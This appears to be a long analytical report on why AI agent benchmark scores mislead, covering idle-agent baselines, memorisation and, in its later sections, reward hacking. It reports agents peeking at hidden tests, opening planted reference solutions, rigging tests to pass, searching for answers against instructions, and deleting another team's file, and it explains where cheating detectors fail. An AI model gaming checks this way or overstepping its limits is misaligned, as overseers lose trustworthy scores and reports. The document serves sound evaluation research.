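The risk of failure was half as high when the supervisor approved the work, but only a little lower when the shopper did. Both judges are language models, so the difference comes from what they were shown and what they checked for. A conversation cut off in the middle of the task received a reward of 0, but the panel rated it 4.6 out of 7, the highest rating of any deliberately weakened version of the agent.

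The mismatch has at least two plausible causes. A customer cannot tell from a polite conversation whether the refund went through. The customer and the company may also want different things, as with the airline loophole, so a forbidden refund can please the customer and still count as a failure.

The panel members were also not real customers. Someone who waited two weeks for a refund that never came would presumably change their rating. The study is good evidence against using satisfaction at the end of a conversation as a measure of success. It has much less bearing on reviews such as METR's, in which experts examined the work itself and knew what it had to do.

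### Epoch's employee standard

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch holds agents to the standard it sets for its own staff. None of the six met it, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

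An October round with slightly older models shows how demanding the standard is. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each of the six models received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

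*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports scores on a rubric of requirements that a human employee would also have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

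The 65% is partial credit, and an employee could need more than 35% of the usual time to finish the job, because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee using that report would have to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusion, however many other requirements the report met. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples.

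These results are closer to real employment than most tests, but they cover few tasks, with one attempt each, at a single organisation. The choice of tasks also makes complete success less likely. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. Dropping the tasks models can already do leaves the ones they can't, so the results will understate how much of the organisation's work models can take over. The human patches in METR's study suggest also grading employees' own first drafts, without telling the graders who wrote them. Some of those drafts would probably score below 100% too.

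### Ranking agents with scores that are too high

A common reply is that inflated scores can still rank agents correctly and show progress if every agent's success rate is too high by a similar proportion. METR takes a moderate version of this view. It says its results don't rule out using benchmarks to compare models, only treating a score as a direct measure of usefulness.

Whether the reply holds depends on one quantity. Assuming that people would reject whatever the checker fails:

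acceptance rate = recorded success rate × share of recorded successes that people accept

Excluding successes that involved violations can change how agents rank, because the share of successes without violations can vary a great deal between agents. On τ-bench's retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher recorded success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking, at 68% against 61%. But only 24% of Mistral's successes were free of violations, compared with 44% of Kimi's, so excluding the rest put Kimi ahead, at 27% against 16%. GPT-5 came first on both measures, but it was also the judge. Bodhwani and colleagues found that judges favoured agents from their own model family by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, so a different judge might have given GPT-5 a smaller lead.

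A separate judge is more likely to agree with a test about which of two agents is better when their scores are far apart. In *GAUGE*, the supervisor-style judge ranked the 25 agents almost exactly as the checker did, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' average rewards differed by less than 0.1, the judge preferred the one with the lower reward 31% of the time (confidence interval 12% to 50%), compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart. More than half of the pairs in the top half of the ranking were within 0.1 of each other. A developer choosing between two good agents will therefore often face a close comparison, and a high overall correlation is poor evidence that average reward can show which of the two is better.

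The evidence on progress over time is weaker. In METR's study, the adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the recorded success rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). Among models that led the field at release, the difference was only 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in scikit-learn the acceptance rate rose faster than the success rate.

Even if the difference of 9.6 points a year is real, it does not show that passing patches are getting worse. On 95 tasks, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 30 patches that passed the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about 15 months later, produced 63. That is a rise of about 28 points a year. If maintainers had always accepted half of the passing patches, the acceptance rate would have risen by only about 14 points a year, and this 14-point shortfall is larger than the 9.6 points METR measured.

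To rely on a score for ranking agents, testers would need the same people to review a sample of each agent's passing work without knowing which agent produced it. The samples have to be fairly large. METR had about 60 passing patches for each of its three newest models. With samples of that size, two acceptance rates near 50% have to differ by about 18 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

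Testers would also have to repeat the review for new models, because developers train them against automatic checkers, and the aspects of the work that checkers test may improve faster than the rest. In one comparison in METR's data that fits this pattern, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, nine more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Most of the gain came from patches that now passed the tests but that the maintainers still rejected for poor code quality.

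## Success without the ability being tested

An agent can end a task in the right state without using the ability the task is supposed to test. On τ-bench, for example, an agent that does nothing passes some of the tasks in which it should look up the rules and refuse a request. A success is evidence of an ability only to the extent that agents without it would have failed.

### An agent that does nothing

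Zhu and colleagues ran an agent on τ-bench that returns an empty response and stops. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, or 19 out of 50, and 6% of the retail tasks. (*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) puts the retail figure slightly lower, at 5 tasks out of 115.)

The checker compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, also looks for a required piece of text in the agent's messages. In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should check whether the ticket is refundable and refuse if it is not. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and this task requires no text, so an agent that does nothing also passes. A second trivial agent, which prints the whole database, scored 40% and 9.6%, because it also passes tasks whose required text is as short as "4".

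An agent built on GPT-4o scored about 35% on the airline tasks, three points below the silent agent. With only 50 tasks, a gap that small could be due to chance. More importantly, the 35% could have come entirely from tasks that the silent agent also passes, so it doesn't show that the GPT-4o agent changed a single booking correctly. Repeating the tasks favours the silent agent even more, because its pass^k (the share of tasks passed on all k attempts) stays at 38% for every k.

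Later models often scored lower still. When Kapoor and colleagues made 14 runs on the same tasks with models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, GPT-5 passed 30% and DeepSeek R1 passed 10%. An agent that does nothing passes more tasks than GPT-5 did, but that doesn't make it better at customer service, because an agent that tries to help can fail tasks that an idle one passes. DeepSeek R1 passed only five tasks, so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that the idle agent passes, perhaps by making changes it should have refused to make.

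Developers have since corrected many of the airline tasks, mostly for other reasons. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 and drops the rest because of wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or similar faults. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, released a corrected version called τ³-bench in March 2026. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counted changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks in that version.

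The flaw survived these corrections. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested an agent that does nothing on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. It presumably used the corrected version, since it also covers banking tasks that first appeared with τ³-bench. The reference solution changes nothing in the database on 24 of the airline tasks, and the idle agent got full marks on 23 of those. If the set still has 50 tasks, this agent would now score 46%, more than on the original. It failed the remaining task because that task also requires the agent to tell the customer something. Adding a similar requirement to the other 23 would be an easy repair, provided that the required text is hard to produce by accident.

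Not every suite has this problem. In the same audit, an empty run failed all 72 tasks that the researchers kept from Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, two suites of command-line work. But Zhu and colleagues found that an idle agent passes 4.4% of WebArena tasks, because the model judge accepts an empty reply when the right answer is "N/A".

### A script that solves every game

An agent may be able to succeed by following a fixed routine, even on tasks where doing nothing fails. ALFWorld is a set of text games about household chores that researchers use to compare ways of training agents. In a typical game, the player must clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet within 50 steps. The player gives commands such as "go to cabinet 4" and reads a description of what is there. Researchers have taken success rates of around 90% as evidence that trained agents look around and act on what they see.

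Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a script that does very little of this. It uses a table of how often each kind of object lay in each kind of place in the training games, and it searches the most frequent places first. At each place it opens anything that is closed and checks only whether the target object is there. When it finds the object, it runs a fixed sequence for that type of chore, such as take, clean and place. In one game it checked cabinets 6 and 5, found the bowl in cabinet 4 and finished in ten steps.

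The script solved all 134 games in rooms that do not appear in training, taking 9.7 steps on average. ALFWorld's built-in expert, a hand-written program with access to the game's hidden state, solved 90.3%. The best trained agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, solved 91.8%, two games more than the expert and eleven fewer than the script. The script failed two of the 140 games in familiar rooms. In one of them, a ladle was on the dining table, which came after 27 cabinets in the script's search order.

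People wrote the script's sequences for each type of chore, while the trained agent had to learn them. The script's success shows that following a routine is enough to win these games, but not that trained agents follow one. Chen and Chen had to change the games to find out what the agents do.

### Two sources for one fact

A second version of the script, which ignores the descriptions, also solved all 134 games. It reads the list of currently allowed actions, which trained agents also receive at every step. The list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when bowl 1 is in cabinet 4.

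Chen and Chen therefore altered the two inputs separately. In one test they blanked out every description and left the list unchanged. In another they added decoys to the list, so that it included taking the target object at every place and no longer showed where the object was. A third test combined both changes.

| Player, 134 unfamiliar games | Normal | Descriptions emptied | Decoy list | Both |
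|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that reads descriptions | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| Script that reads the list | 100% | – | 18.7% | – |
| Untrained 7B model | 18.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.2% |
| 7B model trained with GiGPO | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% |
| 1.5B model trained with GiGPO | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% |
| 1.5B model trained with GRPO | 60.5% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 6.7% |

(GiGPO is a variant of the training method GRPO that also gives credit to individual steps.)

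The ordinary success rate does not show how much an agent relies on each source of information about where things are. The best agent won three-quarters of the games without any descriptions. It won only 23.9% without either source, so it does use this information, but either source alone was enough for most games. The agent trained with GRPO relied much more on the descriptions and kept less than a third of its success without them.

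Chen and Chen also tested single decisions. They took a saved moment from a game, edited one input so that the right next action changed, and measured how far the agent followed:

responsiveness = ± (probability of the action after the edit − probability before it)

A score of 1 means the agent follows the edit completely, and 0 means it ignores the edit. The 7B agent scored 0.50 for edits to the description and 0.25 for edits to the list. The 1.5B agent, which had the same training, scored 0.24 for the description and 0.44 for the list.

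A further test made 30% of actions such as taking or cleaning fail, with only the message "Nothing happens." The script never checks whether its actions worked, so its success rate fell to 33.6%. Adding a rule to repeat an action after that message brought the rate back to 100%. The 7B agent repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases but still won 87.3% of the games, because it detected the failure later, when its next action was not allowed. This added 7.4 steps per game. The agent used the feedback poorly but did far better than the original script, so it has evidently learned more than a fixed routine.

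### How far the altered games can be trusted

Chen and Chen warn that agents may fail the altered games only because they saw nothing like them in training. This makes the failures harder to interpret than the successes. The 7B agent won 74.6% of the games with empty descriptions without having trained on any, so it can't have needed descriptions to win those games. The 23.9% is less clear, since a decoy list with no descriptions might confuse even an agent that reads well. Chen and Chen suggest training a control agent on altered games to tell whether the failures come from unfamiliarity or poor reading.

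One of their tests removed the list of actions altogether, and every agent scored zero. That test isn't used to measure perception, because the list also supplies the exact names of objects. Without it, the 7B agent asked for "coffee table 1" where the game expects "coffeetable 1".

The experiment tested six small models from one family, with one run per game, and gave them all the list. Agents that train without it may depend more on the descriptions. The script also benefits from the similarity between ALFWorld's rooms, and a fixed search order would do worse where objects are in less predictable places.

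Whether the leak matters depends on what the agent will be used for. A household robot isn't given a list of the objects within reach, so passing a test by reading such a list is poor evidence that an agent could run a robot. Office software does show its users which buttons work, so an agent for that software can legitimately use this information.

### Remembering the answer

An agent can also pass a test because its model was trained on the solution. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from popular public projects whose fixes are also public. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. That alone doesn't show how much memorization raises the score, because a model might have solved those tasks anyway.

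Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the effect by disguising the projects. They reworded each issue, renamed the project's files, functions and classes (the class QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), changed the order of definitions, and rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same. A program then translated each agent's patch back into the original names so that the usual tests could check it.

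| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its larger drop isn't comparable with the others. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0.

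The disguise might simply make the code harder to work with. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 17.27% both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise doesn't make the code harder, but the evidence is weak because the model solved only about 19 tasks. If the disguise had reduced its successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a drop that small.

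The drop also combines the effects of two kinds of memory. A model may have memorized the fix itself, or it may just be familiar with a famous project. In one task from Django, a popular web framework, an agent went almost straight to the faulty file and finished in 37 actions. With the project disguised, it took 217 actions to produce the same patch. Familiarity with Django helps people who work on Django, but not a company whose code wasn't in the model's training data. For that company, the disguised score is probably the better guide.

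Comparing an agent's code with the published solution can catch verbatim copying. *E2E-SWE* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild public projects from a specification, measured the share of 12-token stretches in the new code that also occur in the original. This share was above half on 24 to 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but never reached half for eight other models. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found no sign of verbatim copying in passing solutions to its own refactoring tasks. It also reports that Anthropic screens several SWE-bench suites for memorised problems and excludes the flagged ones from its headline scores. Such a screen misses cases where a model has memorised the bug's location and cause but writes different code to fix it.

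### Trivial scores beside every success rate

The easiest precaution is to run a few agents that obviously lack the ability being tested and publish their scores. Of the ten suites that Zhu and colleagues audited, only GAIA reported such scores, which came from a plain search engine. These agents should be chosen to suit the test. An agent that does nothing suits tests where some tasks require no change, one that guesses suits tests with few possible answers, and a simple script suits tests whose tasks resemble each other.

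These runs can also expose faults before a test is published. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, includes a program that presses a random valid key on every trial. After its first run, the developers tightened, replaced or dropped four checks that random presses had passed too easily. The random program still averages 31.3 points overall, partly because it gets credit for reaching the end of the experiment, so a score of 35 is very little evidence of an agent's ability.

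*GoldiBench* (2026) gives a more reassuring result. It tests agents on using professional editing software to make one image match another. On the mid-level tasks in three photo-editing applications, GPT-6.1 passed 51% to 73% in four rounds. A program that tried random edits and kept the best passed 3% to 6% with four tries and 8% to 26% with 64, so luck explains little of the model's score.

To read a score against a guessing baseline b, suppose that an agent knows the answer to a share a of the questions and guesses the rest. Its score is then a + (1 − a)b, and solving for a gives the normalised score described earlier, with full marks as the reference:

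a = (score − b) / (1 − b)

If guessing earns 25%, a score of 70% means the agent knew about 60% of the answers, and 40% means it knew about 20%. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) rescales its overall score this way. It fills in missing answers with uninformative ones, so an agent that delivers nothing gets zero after rescaling, the same as one that answers without looking.

When the baseline is an agent that does nothing, the same formula instead gives the lowest possible success rate on the tasks that agent fails. Doing nothing passes 19 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27. Even if Opus 4.1 passed all of those 19, it must have passed at least 8 of the other 31, or 26%, which matches the formula: (0.54 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.26. It is also possible that all 27 successes were among the 31.

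| Agent | Score on all 50 tasks | Possible success rate on the 31 tasks that silence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 26–87% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44% | 10–71% |
| GPT-4o agent, 2024 | 35% | 0–56% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 0–48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 0–16% |

The ranges are so wide that the total is nearly useless for comparing these agents. Testers could easily fix this by publishing separate success rates for the 19 tasks and the 31. An agent that grants every request would do badly on the 19, and an idle agent would do badly on the 31.

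The script scores 100% on ALFWorld, so the formula divides by zero. A success rate on those games can't show that an agent has an ability the script lacks.

### Altered, new and private tasks

A baseline shows what a test requires, while altered tasks can show what a particular agent relies on. The alterations need checking, because they may make a task harder in some unrelated way. The script that reads descriptions won every game with the decoy list, so those games could still be won. Chen and Chen also made edits that shouldn't matter, such as listing the same objects in a different order. These changed the 7B agent's choices about as much as simply asking it again. For the disguised software projects, Chen and colleagues ran each reordered or rewritten project's tests to check that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

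Testing agents on unpublished tasks, or on tasks newer than the model, deals with memorised answers more directly than blocking the internet during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) stops agents from looking up solutions while they work, but its public fixes are older than the models it tests, so a model may have memorised them.

Scores on new tasks are hard to compare with scores on old ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the 110 newer tasks, a gap of nearly 30 points. Disguising the old projects lowered its score by only 11 points, so the newer tasks are probably harder as well as unfamiliar.

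Generating tasks automatically provides a supply of new ones, but the results have to carry over to real tasks. *GoldiBench* had two language models write 250 tasks each and found no sign that either had an advantage on the tasks it wrote. One of them, GLM-5.3, passed 5.6% of its own mid-level tasks and 2.8% of the other model's, but the gap was about as large for some models that had written none of the tasks. Nine models passed an average of 2.3% of the generated mid-level tasks and 2.5% of comparable real ones. The models' rankings by pass rate differed considerably between the two sets, probably because nearly every attempt failed. Their rankings by how close their edits came to the target image were similar, with a correlation of 0.78.

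Using new and private tasks doesn't stop an idle agent or a fixed routine from passing, since neither depends on having seen the answers. An agent that did nothing would still have passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench if they had been secret from the start.

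## Agents that exploit the scoring

An agent can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, or by breaking the task's rules, instead of doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or cheating. Agents have looked up published answers, read files meant only for the checker, altered the programs that scored them and made up results. They often seem to know that people don't want this. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

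METR counts an agent as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test or uses strategies that the task disallows. NIST counts any solution that goes against the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no stated rule, because the measurement then fails. NIST's definition is a poor standard for deciding whether a model is dishonest, but it is the right one for deciding what a score shows. An agent that copies a published answer hasn't demonstrated any skill, even if nobody told it not to look.

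### Why a good checker can fail with a stronger agent

If a checker passes a stable share of failed attempts, testers can measure that share and correct for it. Take the earlier example of a checker that passes 85% of genuine successes and 5% of failures, where an agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks scores 29%. Suppose a second agent also succeeds on 30%, but is better at finding flaws in tests. It exploits the scoring on 40% of the tasks it would otherwise fail, and 90% of these exploits work. The checker then passes this share of its failures:

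0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.39

The agent's recorded success rate is 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.39 × 0.7 = 53%. Correcting that figure with the old error rates raises it to (0.53 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 60%, twice the true rate of 30%. Those error rates were measured on weaker agents and no longer apply, even though the checker is the same.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a team at UC Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making every test report a pass. Nobody could have predicted this exploit by auditing ordinary patches.

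More capable agents can find more exploits, but it is less clear whether they use them more often. NIST cites an experiment with impossible versions of common tests, in which more capable models generally cheated more. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between ability and cheating across 22 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none. How developers train a model therefore seems to matter at least as much as its ability.

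When developers train a model by rewarding high scores, an exploit that works earns the same reward as honest work, so training reinforces it. The rate of exploits also varies widely by type of task. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general HCAST tasks in 2025 but in over 30% on RE-Bench, where agents try to get the highest score they can.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

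In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than with any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the model's 50% time horizon in two other ways:

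| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task legitimately |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | The model could have done it legitimately |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well as on its other runs at tasks of that length |

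The way cheated runs are counted can greatly change an agent's score. Suppose an agent attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves three, fails three and cheats to pass the other four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheated runs count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 50% if they are left out. In METR's formula, with a slope of 0.8, these rates correspond to time horizons of about 5.5, 46 and 16 hours, so the highest is about eight times the lowest.

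METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and an agent that obtains the answer to a long task by cheating hasn't shown that it can do the task. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate extends from less than two working days to more than five working years. Discarding them probably also biases the estimate, since an agent has the most reason to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise do.

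The 11.3-hour horizon looks the most solid. It counts cheating as failure, which is correct for measuring how often the model did the task as set. As a measure of ability, it's probably too low, because the model may have cheated on some tasks it could have solved without cheating. But it could also be too high, because METR can only count the cheating it detects. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's instructions can change how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have produced a different horizon.

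How cheating was scored made less difference for GPT-5.4, an earlier model. gentic.news reports METR's figures for it as about 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if it counts as success. The second figure is 2.3 times the first, compared with at least 24 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This inference is reasonable but much weaker than a measurement, because the trend cannot show whether a particular model departs from it, and the model may have exploited the other benchmarks as well.

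### An audit of 1,518 security runs

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode published a larger study of the same problem in July 2026. They ran 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles from the Cybench suite. In each puzzle, the agent has to break into a deliberately flawed program and find a hidden string, the "flag", that proves it succeeded. The puzzles come from past competitions, so people have published solutions, and the agents could search the web.

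Every model attempted every puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs in all. The baseline instructions did not mention cheating. The standard ones told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look online or in the test's own files for the flag or a solution. The severe ones listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

A model judge read each transcript, and a program searched it for suspicious patterns. When their results differed, the judge reviewed the transcript again, and a person settled the remaining cases. The researchers added the program because the judge had missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. After they dropped one model's standard runs, in which it had mostly stopped without doing anything, 1,495 runs remained.

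A run counted as a legitimate solve only if it passed without any sign of cheating. The column that leaves out runs with cheating follows from the published counts:

| Instructions | All passes | Legitimate solves | Solve rate without the runs that cheated | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.5% | 26.1% | 38.9% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 44.3% | 18.6% |
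| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 37.6% | 8.5% |

At baseline, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Searching for published solutions accounted for part or all of the cheating in 161 of 167 runs. The researchers had not forbidden this at baseline and had supplied the search tool. The passes that involved cheating are therefore poor evidence of hacking skill, but they don't show that the models defied their instructions.

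Excluding the runs with cheating would have hidden most of the problem at baseline, since the remaining runs had a pass rate of 38.9%, close to the raw rate. Under the standard instructions, excluding them gives a higher pass rate than the raw one, because attempts to cheat often failed. Only a third of the runs with cheating passed, compared with 44% of the others.

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.8 legitimately solved 8 of 23 puzzles at baseline and 20 with standard instructions, so at baseline it had evidently looked up answers to many puzzles that it could solve. GPT-5.4 went from 2 legitimate solves to 9. Cheating did inflate GPT-5.4's baseline score fivefold, as Kouremetis and colleagues say, since only two of its ten passes were legitimate, but the number of puzzles it was able to solve was much closer to ten than to two.

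Across the 21 models with usable runs under both sets of instructions, the pass rate under the standard instructions was 42.4%, or 26.9% after excluding passes that the audit attributed to cheating. When told not to cheat, the models solved 36.0% of tasks legitimately. The raw pass rate therefore overstated what they could do by about 6 points, while the audited rate understated it by about 9. If the audit missed some cheating under the standard instructions, the overstatement was larger.

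Instructions reduced cheating with almost no downside, but didn't eliminate it. Under the severe instructions, 14 models had no cheated passes and eight still had at least one. In seven runs, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. The number of runs in which a model searched the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25, while the number in which a model searched the test's own machine for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not searched the machine at baseline did so under the instructions.

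Results for single models are less certain. Even when a model cheated in neither run, its result on the same puzzle differed between two sets of instructions 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore advise readers to ignore differences of four puzzles or fewer. The changes for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 are much larger than that.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

An audit depends on someone recognising cheating in a transcript. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) instead deliberately gives agents a chance to cheat, by adding a folder with the reference solution and the checker's tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. A monitor records any access to these files, so no judge has to interpret what the agent did.

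They ran five models with increasingly specific warnings and published the share of runs in which the agent opened the files:

| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Do not exploit a possible information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
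| Do not open solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning in the second row the most realistic case, because test designers can't forbid a flaw they don't know about. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose, but each condition had fewer than 90 runs, so the increase could be chance. In one run with an explicit ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned that an order not to *read* the files might still allow it to run them.

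The top row is hard to interpret. Roth and colleagues write that a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the note they reproduce only explains what the files are for. An agent that had not been warned broke no stated rule by opening them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. A customer would probably view that differently from concealed copying, although the score would be equally uninformative.

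These rates are lower bounds on cheating, since the monitor covers only the planted files. They also don't measure how much cheating raised the scores, because an agent may open a file and gain nothing from it. Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, possibly because difficulty pushes them to cheat. But Roth and colleagues measured difficulty by how long models took, and an agent that works longer has more chances to come across the folder.

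### Finding cheating in a transcript

Most tests have no planted files, so testers have to look for cheating afterwards, and asking the agent isn't enough. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

*BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 runs and found reward hacking in 314 (69%). The agents typically did legitimate work first and exploited the scoring partway through, so neither a scan of the initial set-up nor a check of the final answer would have caught it.

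A model judge that reads the whole transcript does better, at least in simple cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and compared several ways of detecting cheating with human review. The model judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Long research tasks are much harder to audit. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes HackBench, which researchers at Meta built to test whether detectors can find cheating in such tasks. It contains 169 runs in which an agent cheated while trying to improve a machine-learning result. A detector has to read the transcript and identify the exact commands the agent used to cheat. The typical run has 264 commands, and only one is part of the cheating.

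In 41 of the runs, the agent cheated on its own. Agents rarely cheated when the instructions prohibited it, so the researchers made the other 128 runs from honest transcripts. They had a model insert cheating and change the later output to match. Two more models checked the results, and people decided the cases where those two disagreed.

HackBench scores a detector by its precision P and recall R, here counted over commands instead of episodes, and combines the two into one figure for each run:

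F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best detector, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 of 64.88 out of 100, with an average precision of 69.68 and an average recall of 72.64. The average F1 can be lower than both because a run with high precision may have low recall. Muse Wonder, one of Meta's models, came second with 61.47, and the other six models scored between 32 and 53.

The F1 score depends on whether a detector flags the exact command, so an F1 of 65 does not mean that the detector would sort 65% of runs correctly. A detector that flags the command next to the right one gets no credit, even though that would be enough for a tester who only wants to know whether the agent cheated. But every run in HackBench contains cheating, so the score doesn't show how often a detector would flag an agent that didn't cheat. Li and colleagues also used a model to find candidates for the natural cases, so the test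 leaves out any cheating that the model missed.

An audit that misses some cheating can still rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose one agent solves 40 of 100 tasks without cheating, while another solves 30 and passes 30 more by cheating. A perfect audit would put the first agent ahead by 40 to 30, but an audit that catches only 60% of the cheated passes would miss 12 of them and put the second agent ahead by 42 to 40.

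### Why cheating rates from different tests don't compare

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It ranks 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's cheating rate is the share of its runs that involve cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

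Differences that large between models tested on the same scenarios are good evidence that some models cheat far more than others. With only 25 scenarios, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% is too small to show which of the two cheats more.

But Gray Swan uses a broad definition of cheating. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a serious fault, but it's overreach rather than an attempt to fool a checker. A cheating rate of 62.8% or 0.8% therefore doesn't show how many of a model's successes on other tests are false.

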